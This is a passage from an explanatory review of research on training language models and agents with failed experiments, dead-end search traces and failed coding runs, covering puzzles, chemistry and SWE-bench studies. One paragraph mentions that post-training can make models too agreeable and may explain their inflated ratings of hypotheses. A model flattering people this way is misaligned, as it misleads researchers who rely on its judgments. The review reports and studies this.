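But the method could also cause the exaggeration. GPT-4 was imitating participants, and if its imitations pay closer attention to a message than real people do, or vary less in their responses, the effects will come out too large regardless of what journal papers the model was trained on. Language models also don't always exaggerate effects. Bansal and colleagues found that they underestimate large ones in machine learning.

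In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. The fifteen models, none newer than GPT-5.2's generation, got between 14% and 26% of the 405 questions right. Human experts got about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% when they thought only an experiment could settle the question, and about 80% when they thought the result was very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. An agent with this weakness would struggle to estimate the value of information, because it couldn't tell which experiments it could safely skip.

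Overconfidence differs from optimism, though, because a model can also be too sure that an experiment will fail. Accuracy scores like these do not separate the two errors. The questions would also tend to hide optimism because they came from published papers, whose results have been through much the same filter as the training data. A model that always expected an effect might therefore often be right.

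Clinical trials would make a better test because public registries list them before anyone knows the results. Lee suggests giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed trials, asking for each trial's probability of success, and comparing the answers with what happened. Lee predicts that the models will give failed trials too high a probability of success. But any imperfect forecaster will do that for some failed trials, so comparing the average forecast with the overall success rate would be more revealing.

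Researchers do not seem to have run this test yet. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (November 2026), an audit of how well models forecast whether cancer trials will be completed, mentions no study of trial outcomes that checks predicted probabilities with either of the two standard methods. One is a reliability curve, which plots predicted probabilities against how often the event happened. The other is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect.

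The existing studies mostly measure how well a model ranks or classifies trials, but a model can rank trials well while being far too optimistic. Suppose that 20% of trials succeed, and that a model gives every successful trial a 90% chance of success and every failed one an 80% chance. It ranks the trials perfectly, but its average forecast is 82%. Its Brier score is 0.51, much worse than the 0.16 from always forecasting 20%, which doesn't rank the trials.

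### Why models rarely propose a null hypothesis

The skew might also carry over into the ideas that models suggest. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the puzzle, some background and the hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the hypotheses. Then they asked 26 language models to suggest the same number of hypotheses for each puzzle as the preprint had.

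A classifier counted null hypotheses, which predict that an effect others might expect is absent. Authors proposed at least one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did this far less often. For 90.6% of the papers with a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. The gap remained when the models were given the paper's full introduction, and agents with web search also rarely proposed null hypotheses.

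A scientist may well propose an effect without expecting to find it. The effect might have only a 30% chance of being real, but finding it would be worth the trouble. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that some authors also had an advantage, because they will have seen preliminary results before settling on their hypotheses.

Their other main finding is more about research judgment. They asked scientists to rate model-generated hypotheses about the scientists' own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Models rated the hypotheses too, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these measures. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, which would give an agent little basis for dropping an idea.

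Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training data as one explanation for why models propose so few null hypotheses. Another is post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give answers that people like, which can make it too agreeable. They tested the post-training explanation on base models, which have not been post-trained, and found that these did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Post-training is therefore probably not the main reason models propose so few, although it could still explain their generous ratings.

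The wording of the prompt could also matter, because a request for hypotheses sounds like a request for effects. When Bao and colleagues changed the rating task's instructions to explicitly encourage extreme scores, the standard deviation of the models' ratings rose by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

The rarity of null hypotheses in papers may explain much of why models seldom propose them. If 0.8% of papers contain a null hypothesis, a model that always gives its most likely answer will almost never propose one, even if its training data is a representative sample of what scientists propose. Measuring how much publication bias adds would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the missing null results and one without, which Bao and colleagues did not do.

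Training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on scientists' ratings improved its judgments of hypotheses without adding any failed experiments. In biology, it then picked the hypothesis that a scientist thought more likely to be true in 67% of pairs. The best existing reward model tested managed about 55% across all fields. But Qwen3-14B learned scientists' opinions rather than experimental results, and those opinions were biased, since the scientists preferred to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work.

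If models discourage researchers from testing null hypotheses, later models will learn from an even more skewed literature. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share with no null statement had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then it rose sharply. Having a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts did not change how often they contained null statements, so AI editing alone is an unlikely cause. The timing does not show that AI caused the rise, because researchers may have moved to topics with more data, where results are more often significant.

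### Chemistry with the failures put back

In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a recipe for growing crystals would work, using old laboratory notebooks that recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones. When they tried ingredients the laboratory had not used before, the model's recipes succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for recipes based on the chemists' intuition. The failures were essential because a model can't learn to separate successes from failures without examples of both. But the study compared the model with human chemists, so it does not show how much each failed experiment added.

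Notebooks include failures, but only of the experiments that chemists chose to run, so keeping every failure doesn't solve the selective labels problem. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, found that chemists kept returning to a small number of popular ingredients and conditions. Jia's team ran 548 experiments with randomly generated recipes and found no correlation between popularity and success. Models trained on a smaller set of random experiments also outperformed models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

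Toniato and colleagues (2025) used failed reactions to train a language model. According to IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate*, the model first learned to predict the products of chemical reactions from successful examples in US patents. The researchers then refined it with reinforcement learning on two smaller datasets. One contained more than 500 well-understood reactions of a single type, all successful. Reactions of this type have only a few possible unexpected products, so the researchers could generate the failures themselves. The other contained real laboratory results, including failures.

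With at least 40 failures for every success, ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck because the model is rarely right and so rarely receives a reward. The researchers instead adjusted the model's internal representation of reactions until the successful ones lay close together, with a clear boundary between them and the failures. They then judged each newly predicted reaction by which side of the boundary it fell on.

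The resulting model was over 10% better at predicting successful reactions than a model trained on the patents without the failures. Some of that gain may have come from extra training on the relevant kinds of reaction. However, IBM Research also reports that fine-tuning on both successes and failures worked better than fine-tuning on successes alone, which is a more direct test of what the failures contribute. The model's task was to predict a reaction's products, and the researchers did not test whether it could choose which reaction to try next.

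Mara Graziani, who led the study, says the method is most useful when failures are plentiful and successes are rare. She also points out that the study's failures were not random, because each attempt started from background knowledge and an educated guess. A research agent's logs can easily have forty failures for each success, but many of those are bugs, like the one in the leaf project's averaging script, rather than educated guesses that turned out wrong.

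## Does training on search traces with dead ends teach better search?

The chemistry models learned from separate attempts, each with its own outcome. In a research project, later choices depend on earlier results, as they do in a puzzle solved by trial and error. Most controlled tests of training on dead ends use puzzles because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of them and check every answer.

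### A search written out as text

Gandhi and colleagues gave each Countdown problem four numbers and a target between 10 and 100. The possible moves form a tree whose root is the four starting numbers. Each branch combines two of the remaining numbers into one by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, so one number is left after three moves. If that number equals the target, the path from the root is a solution.

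A search trace records the current numbers and the target, the operations tried and the numbers they leave, moves to other points in the tree, and checks of whether the goal has been reached. It never gives a reason for trying one branch before another or for skipping one, so a model can learn such preferences only from the order of the moves.

This example is condensed from *Guided Stream of Search*, a follow-up by Moon, Park and Song (2024). The numbers are 56, 58, 15 and 8, and the target is 25.

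| Search trace | Clean solution |
|---|---|
| 58 − 56 = 2, leaving 15, 8, 2 | 58 − 56 = 2, leaving 15, 8, 2 |
| 8 × 2 = 16, leaving 15, 16 | 15 + 8 = 23, leaving 2, 23 |
| 15 + 16 = 31, not 25 | 2 + 23 = 25, goal reached |
| 16 − 15 = 1, not 25 | |
| Back to 15, 8, 2 | |
| 15 × 2 = 30, leaving 8, 30 | |
| 30 − 8 = 22, not 25 | |
| 8 + 30 = 38, not 25 | |
| Back to 15, 8, 2 | |
| 15 + 8 = 23, leaving 2, 23 | |
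| 2 + 23 = 25, goal reached | |

Gandhi and colleagues produced 500,000 traces with twelve simple search programs. Some programs were depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying the next, and others were breadth-first, keeping several branches open. About 285,000 of the traces reached the target. The researchers trained a model with 250 million weights on all 500,000 traces, and an identical model on clean solutions to the same problems, with the same number of weight updates.

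The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions, even though the clean-solution model had seen far more correct solutions. The search model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from. However, those programs did their arithmetic perfectly, while the model had to do its own and made about two errors per trace.

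Three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on its own successful traces then improved the model by about 5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short traces improved it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a sample of training problems on which the search programs had failed. They also solved about 4% of a harder sample that none of the programs could solve, so they had learned a little more than their examples contained.

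### What the comparison leaves open

Some of the gap between the two models may come from extra tries rather than from exposure to dead ends. The search model could write up to 4,096 tokens and got credit if a correct path appeared anywhere in them, while the other model in effect had one try.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of failure. A solved trace with dead ends shows which branches failed, how the search recovered and what finally worked, while an unsolved trace shows only legal moves and branches that led nowhere. Gandhi and colleagues trained on both together and did not report a model trained on the 285,000 solved traces alone. However, their model kept improving during the self-improvement rounds, which filtered out unsolved traces.

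Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, came closer to isolating the effect of dead ends. They first trained models on synthetic traces that all ended in a solution, varying how many dead ends came before it. They then trained every model further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights, with the number of dead ends per trace in brackets. Arc-1D is a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of cells.

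| Puzzle | No dead ends | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D (easiest) | 90.1% | 86.9% (1) | 86.1% (2) | 84.8% (3) |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% (1) | 60.8% (2) | 32.4% (3) |
| Sudoku (hardest) | 14.4% | 0.0% (1) | 28.9% (5) | 0.0% (10) |

One dead end per trace greatly improved the Countdown result, but three made it worse than having none. On the easiest puzzle, any dead ends slightly hurt performance. The zeros for Sudoku reflect unstable training rather than a general problem with using ten dead ends, since a different model of the same size did best with ten. In all three models that Cai and colleagues tested, harder puzzles generally needed more dead ends in the warm-up.

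The choice of dead ends in a trace also matters. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways to build warm-up traces. In one, the trace goes back to an earlier step from which the model often succeeds, then finishes from there. In the other, an arbitrary wrong solution is followed by a correct one. Models fitted the first kind more easily, probably because the return follows from what came before.

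There is less evidence about traces that never succeed. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses another arithmetic search task, first trained a model directly on solution traces, and the model wrote inconsistent states and wrong sums. The paper then added an earlier stage of training on random exploration, where the arithmetic and backtracking were valid but the search didn't have to reach the target. This stage was meant to teach the model what a valid trace looks like. Random exploration can teach that, but it gives a model little basis for preferring one direction to another.

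### Backtracking or many direct attempts

A model trained only on clean solutions can also search if many of its answers are sampled and checked. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared this method with backtracking, using the same amount of compute for each. They trained one model on depth-first search traces and another on only the correct paths from those traces. The first wrote one long search per problem, while the second wrote many short answers and was counted as correct if any of them was right.

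The compute a search needs grows faster than its length, because a language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. By the formula that Qin and colleagues use, one search of 4,096 tokens takes their smaller model about as much compute as eleven answers of 512 tokens, though it is only as long as eight.

The direct model won at every budget on Countdown, but the backtracking model won on hard Sudoku boards. The depth of the search tree seems to explain much of the difference, since a Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has more than fifty empty cells. When Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown problems together to make a deeper one, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the larger of two backtracking models lost some of its lead, though results for the smaller one were unclear.

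In the Sudoku experiment, the search program solved 98% of the boards, so the backtracking model's training data contained almost no traces of unsolved boards. The model still beat the direct one.

On Countdown, the backtracking model picked up the weaknesses of the depth-first program it learned from. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, while the direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Making the backtracking model larger did not help, because the program solved only 57% of the problems and the model was already close to that limit. Qin and colleagues also left out one step of each search, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down. This raised the number of test problems solved from 102 to 124 out of 200, so part of the weakness came from writing out every step.

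Reinforcement learning then raised the backtracking model's accuracy to nearly 70% at the largest budget, well above that of the program that had produced its training data, and the model's searches began to differ from the program's. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, solving about 42% of the problems, but its answers became so alike that more samples helped little. Search traces may therefore be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as the only training. Even so, reinforcement learning only brought the backtracking model to about the level the direct model had reached before any reinforcement learning.

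All these results for the direct model assume that checking each answer takes almost no effort. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common answer instead of checking, accuracy fell to about that of a single attempt.

### Failed steps as context and as warnings

A solved trace shows which branch worked, and two methods use that information more deliberately. Moon and colleagues started with a model trained on Countdown searches and collected its failed searches. In each one, they found the last point still on a known correct path, replaced one of the branches the model tried next with the correct step, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. They repeated this until the search succeeded, then trained the model on the result. In a later version of the work, Moon and colleagues call the method guided reinforced self-training.

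The failed branches left in the trace provide context for the correct step. Moon and colleagues first tried giving the model only the opening steps of the correct solution. With two of the three steps supplied, it finished 92% of the problems, but the resulting text was unlike anything it would have written on its own, and they feared that training on it would damage the model's ability to search. Keeping some of the model's own failed attempts before each correct step made the text closer to what the model would write itself.

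After reinforcement learning, this model solved about 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones, compared with about 65% and 66% for a model given reinforcement learning without the guided traces. Rewarding the model for reaching correct intermediate steps added less than one point, so the correct solutions helped more when the model saw them in the middle of its own failed attempts than when they were used to set rewards. But the method needs a known solution to every training problem, and researchers don't have one until their project is finished.

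In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to flag wrong steps. They took part of a correct solution, added a wrong step and then added a special backtrack token. They masked the loss on the wrong step, so the model learned to produce the token after a wrong step without learning to produce the wrong step itself. To solve a problem, a program samples many continuations from the model, sets aside those the model has marked with the token, and chooses the one the model rates most probable from the rest. The program can also go back a step and try again.

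After ordinary training on clean solutions, a model of about a billion weights solved 28.6% of Countdown problems with familiar targets. With the new method, it solved 73.5% using 32 samples and one round of backtracking. It still solved 70.7% with no backtracking, so nearly all the gain came from sampling and discarding bad attempts. Extra samples alone don't explain the gain, because using a separate reward model to choose among eight answers reached only 41.3%, and did worse with 32.

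Of these puzzle studies, this one comes closest to research judgment, because the failures helped the model recognize a bad position. However, four-fifths of the wrong steps in the training data were arithmetic errors or used numbers that weren't available, which correspond to bugs rather than poor directions. The model also gained nothing when it had to write a single answer without sampling, and a model three times the size did worse than before. Yang and colleagues largely fixed this by training on the correct answers that the sampling had found. After three rounds, single answers were more accurate than the sampling itself.

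*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) further separates the skills it teaches. Some training examples continue a good branch, some stop a branch that has broken a rule, and some resume from an earlier point with only a short note about what failed. Such a note would matter more in research, where the full record of a failed branch can be far too long for a model to read.

### Why clean solutions do not teach retreat

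In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) explain mathematically how a model can learn to solve a problem and still get stuck after one wrong turn. They describe a fork with W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link is two points joined by L parallel edges.

The clean training data contains only shortest paths, so the model learns to keep moving forward. At the end of a wrong branch, it has to return all the way to the fork. Each link on the way back has a point where one edge continues the retreat and L edges lead towards the dead end again. The clean data has no examples of this choice, so the model picks more or less at random and continues the retreat with a probability of about 1/L. After a wrong choice, it moves forward to the dead end, as it was trained to do, and has to start the retreat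 again. Getting back through K links therefore takes on the order of L^K tries.

Across all the branches, the expected time grows as W × L^K for this model and as W × K for one that has learned to retreat. With ten branches (W), six links (K) and five edges per link (L), that is 156,250 compared with 60, ignoring constant factors.

Wei and Kim prove that reinforcement learning closes the gap, even when the model is rewarded only for reaching the target and penalized slightly for each step. The model enters wrong branches during its own runs, so training also covers backing out of them. They also prove that a second model can learn to back out by imitating the first model's traces. Some model has to encounter dead ends during training, but they can come from its own runs.

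This proof covers leaving a bad branch but not choosing a good one. Wei and Kim keep every branch at the fork equally likely to be chosen, both before and after training. A research agent with only this skill would abandon dead ends quickly but pick its next direction at random.

The same gap appears in theorem-proving software. *Imitation Learning for Connection-Tableau Construction* (2026) reports that finished proofs contain no step that undoes an earlier one, so a model trained on them gets no training in when to undo a step. The paper suggests training on search traces instead, but does not test this.

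Experiments on larger language models only partly agree with the theory. *BODHI* (2026) placed models at 2,500 dead ends in mazes and measured how likely they were to turn back. Models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to do so than distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's output. When the researchers inserted a misleading step from another problem into a piece of mathematics, reinforcement learning improved recovery by 4% to 29%, depending on the model. Imitation therefore seems to teach less of this skill in practice than it can in Wei and Kim's simple world.

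More backtracking is not a goal in itself. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), which studies harder problems than puzzles, found that reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking. The model did more of it on problems it could solve and less on attempts that failed. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced backtracking but made the traces longer, probably because the model copied the wordiness of its examples.

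### Learning from a learner's whole history

The search programs that produced these traces never got better at searching. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model can learn from records that show a learner improving over many attempts.

"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" trains a single model on the learning histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning programs, each of which learned one small task from scratch. Each history records everything a program saw and did, along with the rewards it received, from its early clumsy attempts to its final skilled ones. The model learns to predict the program's next action from a long stretch of preceding history. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where aₜ is the action, oₜ is the program's current observation and hₜ₋₁ is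 everything before that. Because the program acts more skilfully late in a history than at the start, the model has to work out from past successes and failures how the next attempt should improve in order to predict its actions well.

One test was a dark room, a grid of 81 squares with a hidden goal. The agent knows its own position but discovers the goal only by stepping on it. After training on 2,000 histories, the model could explore a room with a new goal, find it and go straight there in later attempts, without any change to its weights. An otherwise identical model trained only on expert behavior failed to explore or improve in most of the environments. Expert records contain no examples of searching for the goal, because the expert already knows where it is.

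Laskin and colleagues also tested whether the models could improve on mediocre play. They gave both models a record of such play in the dark room and let them continue. The model trained on experts stayed at roughly the same level, while the one trained on histories improved until it was nearly perfect. It needed to see between two and four complete attempts at once, because improvement is visible only across attempts.

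This is the strongest evidence that early failures can teach something that successes do not, but every history came from a program that eventually learned its task. The failures were informative because of their place in a sequence that led to success. Later work, which *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys, often filters or reorders the histories to make the improvement easier to learn.

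Records of research agents may not show much improvement of this kind. The agents in PostTrainBench changed strategy at about 2% of the points where they could have, and a model trained to predict their next action accurately would also learn to keep the same strategy. The amount of data needed is another obstacle. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that the method can require thousands of separate learning runs, and that the resulting ability is unstable and can fade as training continues. Two thousand projects like Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week one would take about 385 years of agent time, though many could run in parallel.

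### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes to test whether models that improve after training on traces learn from the traces' content. They ran A*, a search method that always extends the path that looks shortest overall, and recorded each square it examined, including those off the final route. They trained one model to write this trace and then the route. For another, they shuffled the traces so that each maze was followed by the trace of an unrelated maze and then by its own correct route.

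When the mazes had no loops, a model trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of new ones. Training on real search traces raised this to 79.9%, and training on shuffled traces raised it to 83.3%. With cave-like mazes, the model trained on real traces solved 56.2%. The model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%, even though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, and reinforcement learning did not remove its advantage.

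A mixture of real and shuffled traces did worse than either kind alone, and Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. They did not establish how the irrelevant text helps. Writing it may simply give the model more computation before it answers.

*Position* (2025) also describes a question-answering experiment where wrong intermediate steps with correct final answers trained a model better than correct steps did. Cai and colleagues found that training on traces with wrong answers before reinforcement learning improved the results on some puzzles. An improvement after training on failed explorations is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the failures. A convincing experiment would include a control model trained on equally long failures from unrelated projects.

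This objection applies less to the Countdown results than to the maze experiment. In the maze experiment, the model writes the route after the trace, and it can ignore the trace and still get the route right. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown format, the trace itself has to contain a valid path to the target, so a trace that used the wrong numbers would score zero.

The content of a training trace also shapes a model's behavior, even when it does little for accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school-level arithmetic problems with either the shortest derivation or one containing unnecessary steps. On fairly long problems, models trained on the shortest derivations avoided unnecessary steps in 99.9% of their own derivations, compared with only 40% for models trained on the others. Unnecessary steps matter more in research than in arithmetic, because a single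 unnecessary experiment can take a day.

### From puzzles to research

In Countdown, a model tries a branch by writing a line of text. Each problem has 1,152 possible search paths, and a program can search them all in moments. If each path were a one-hour training run, as in the leaf project, the same search would take 48 days. An agent that learned to explore like these search programs would run out of budget long before finishing. The skill it needs most is choosing what to try first, which is the skill the traces show least directly.

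Some differences between research and Countdown favor backtracking. Research projects are deep, like Sudoku, because a late result may depend on dozens of earlier choices. On Countdown, backtracking lost to running many complete attempts in parallel and keeping the best. That method is much less appealing for research, because running a hundred complete projects is rarely affordable and judging which is best can be difficult.

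Failures can also be more useful in research than in a puzzle. If five careful runs find no benefit from label smoothing, an agent can infer something about similar techniques, and perhaps about what limits the model, whereas learning that 15 + 16 is not 25 helps little with any other branch of the search tree. A study that counts solved puzzles cannot measure how well an agent uses this sort of information, so the puzzle results may understate how much an agent could learn from good records of failure.

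The most serious difference is that a failed check in Countdown reliably marks a dead end, while a research log may record a failure because of a bug, a small dataset or bad luck. In puzzle-like traces, the search turns back after every failed check, so a model trained on them may learn to do the same after a failed experiment. The agents that worked for six days on unpublished questions already gave up ambitious hypotheses after weak tests, and this training could make them do so more often.

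Gandhi and colleagues leave open how well search skills carry over from formal problems to informal ones. The puzzle studies give good reason to expect that dead ends can teach a model to recover from a wrong turn, especially if it then practises on its own. They give much less reason to expect that it will choose better directions, because in most of them a wrong choice wasted little effort.

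## Should a model imitate failed attempts, skip their mistakes or be penalised for them?

Repairing software resembles research more than solving puzzles does. An agent takes dozens of steps on one problem, an early misreading of the code can spoil everything that follows, and there is no sign of whether the work succeeded until the tests run at the end. In most experiments on tasks like this, models trained to imitate entire failed runs did worse than models trained only on successful ones. Failed runs became useful when researchers separated the good steps from the bad ones or used the failures to produce new successes.

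### Why imitation repeats mistakes

Training by imitation minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a set of recorded runs, it is

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

where the sum covers every token the agent wrote, and p is the probability the model gives to that token. A token with a probability of 5% adds about 3.0 to the loss, and one with a probability of 50% adds about 0.7. Training can reduce a token's share of the loss only by making the token more probable, even if it belongs to a mistake.

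Imitation pushes the model hardest toward mistakes it would rarely have made. The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each update raises the recorded token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a mistake with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95, while one with a probability of 90% gets only 0.10. Imitating the leaf project's faulty script would therefore strongly push a model toward including an untrained copy in weight averaging if it would almost never have done so before.

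Loss masking gives each step a weight, w:

loss = −Σ w(step) × log p(token | everything before it)

Ordinary steps have a weight of 1 and masked steps a weight of 0, so the model can learn to recover from a masked mistake without learning to make it.

Agents need that skill because their errors stay in their history while they work. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of an agent's history consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. A small model, Qwen3-8B, completed 40.1% of simulated household tasks when its history contained no failed actions or error messages, and 6.7% when they made up at least 40% of it. Harder tasks produce more errors, which probably explains part of the gap, but deleting the failed turns also improved results. Wang and colleagues conclude that training should teach agents to make fewer of these errors.

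### Masking the harmful steps

Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains tested masking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a much more capable model.

The critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled every step of each run as good, unnecessary or harmful, without access to the run's outcome. Slinko and colleagues masked only the harmful steps. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660.

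| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| Failures | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Masked failures | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes and masked failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The scores for the trained models are averages over at least seven rounds of testing. Adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding masked failures raised it by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The last column shows that masked failures helped the model solve problems more consistently but did not increase the share it could solve at least once.

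A gain of 1.3 points is also close to the variation between training runs. Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data could differ by 1.1 points, and they report repeated training only for the two conditions without successes. Their three models trained only on unmasked failures scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%. The table shows the lowest of these scores. Their average, 28.5%, equals the score for training on successes and unmasked failures together.

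The best model also learned from twice as many runs as the successes-only model, 10,000 against 5,000. The full dataset contained roughly 9,750 successes, so a successes-only model could have been trained on almost as many runs as the best model. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the extra gain required failures or just more runs.

Masking helped even though the critic was poor at finding mistakes. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 60% of the steps it flagged were actually harmful. It masked 7.1% of the steps in failed runs, whereas a manual check of 20 failed runs found that up to 24% of steps were mistakes.

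Masking the steps that the critic labelled harmful in successful runs, as well as in failed ones, lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although this affected only 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs. Training noise may account for some of the drop. The critic also compared each step with an imagined shortest path, so it may have labelled detours harmful when they helped the agent find the answer.

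### What the student copies from its teacher

Most of the improvement in these experiments came from copying a stronger model. Training on successes raised the score by 23.9 points, and training on failures alone raised it by about 21. Slinko and colleagues explain that a student learns two things from a teacher's successful runs: how a more capable model reasons and uses its tools, and which choices lead to a solution. Failed runs still teach the first, because a capable agent that submits the wrong fix may have searched the code sensibly and written a good test to reproduce the bug.

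The jump from 7.0% to 27.7% is therefore weak evidence that failures themselves are instructive, because the student could have picked up the same habits from successes. The 1.3-point gain from adding failures to the successes is a better measure of what failures contribute.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on its own runs rather than those of a stronger teacher. In each run, the model worked through a chain of up to five related pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. One copy was trained on 1,181 unfiltered runs and another on 1,181 filtered runs.

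| Training data | Average of five benchmarks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.608 |
| Unfiltered runs | 0.205 | 0.090 |
| Filtered runs | 0.421 | 0.618 |

GLM-4.6 had written the runs it was trained on, so it could not learn better tool use from a stronger model, but it could still learn to repeat its own mistakes. The result fits the idea that imitating failures helps only when they come from a better agent.

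However, the filtered runs could contain mistakes. GLM-4.6 scored the final code in each run from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the change that human developers had made. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written feedback and could try again, for up to three rounds. The researchers discarded a run only if it never reached 0.8. A filtered run could therefore include a rejected attempt, the criticism and the repair, so the experiment compares unfiltered runs with runs that ended well, not data with and without failures.

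Failures may not explain the whole collapse on SWE-bench Verified either. Slinko and colleagues found that adding an equal number of failures to their successes lowered the score by only 2.4 points. GLM-4.6's score also fell to 0.184 after training on almost 60,000 coding runs from another dataset, and to 0.166 after training on 2,786 runs that each covered a single pull request. Other features of a dataset, such as its format or the kind of task, can evidently lower the score by a comparable amount.

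Some evidence favors imitating whole failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues (2026) that training directly on incorrect reasoning can improve a model's results on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Research agents constantly face such problems, but benchmarks that resemble the training tasks could fail to show this benefit.

### Finding useful steps by restarting

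A critic can only estimate whether a step helped, so Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, tested this by restarting from the middle of failed runs. Their student was a model with 8 billion weights, and the main expert was GPT-4. The tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must buy a product that matches a description, and from ScienceWorld, a text-based world of simple science tasks.

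For each failed expert run, the student took over at five evenly spaced points and tried to finish the task. If it failed from the start but succeeded from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point had probably helped, so Lan and colleagues trained the student on them. If it succeeded from one point but failed from the next, the actions in between were probably harmful. They then looked for a successful recovery from those actions and trained the student only on what came after the harmful ones.

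| Training method | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all expert runs | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Imitate expert successes | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Add the student's own successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Restart from expert failures | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

Both methods in the last two rows gave the student six attempts per task in each round, so extra practice alone does not explain the difference between them. On the smaller WebShop dataset, which had 1,045 expert successes, imitating every run did no worse than imitating only the successes. Warning in the prompt that a run had failed made little difference to imitation, with scores of 37.2%, 40.4% and 54.0%.

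The failed runs contained examples of GPT-4 continuing to search when the first results were unsuitable, which the successes rarely showed. GPT-4 had succeeded on only about 36% of the WebShop tasks, mostly the simpler ones. Students trained on those successes often bought an unsuitable product from the first page of results instead of opening the next page or going back to search again. GPT-4 did look further on harder tasks, but it often failed later for another reason, so filtering out the failed runs removed these examples. After training with restarts, the student completed more tasks that required moving to another page or going back.

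Going back from an unsuitable product is like abandoning a research direction on a small scale, so this is some of the better evidence that a success filter can remove examples of good judgment. The method requires short attempts and a way to restore any earlier state. In the leaf project, saved code and model copies would make restoring earlier states easy. But taking over at five points in a ten-hour project could require dozens of hours of new training runs, and a single continuation from each point might succeed or fail by luck.

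### Using failures to produce new successes

Some failures contain no single step worth masking. *FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overlooks a relevant piece of code early on and then makes its edits in the wrong order. The fix fails even though no individual action is clearly wrong. Bad research directions are often like this, because every experiment can be done competently while the whole line of work is misguided.

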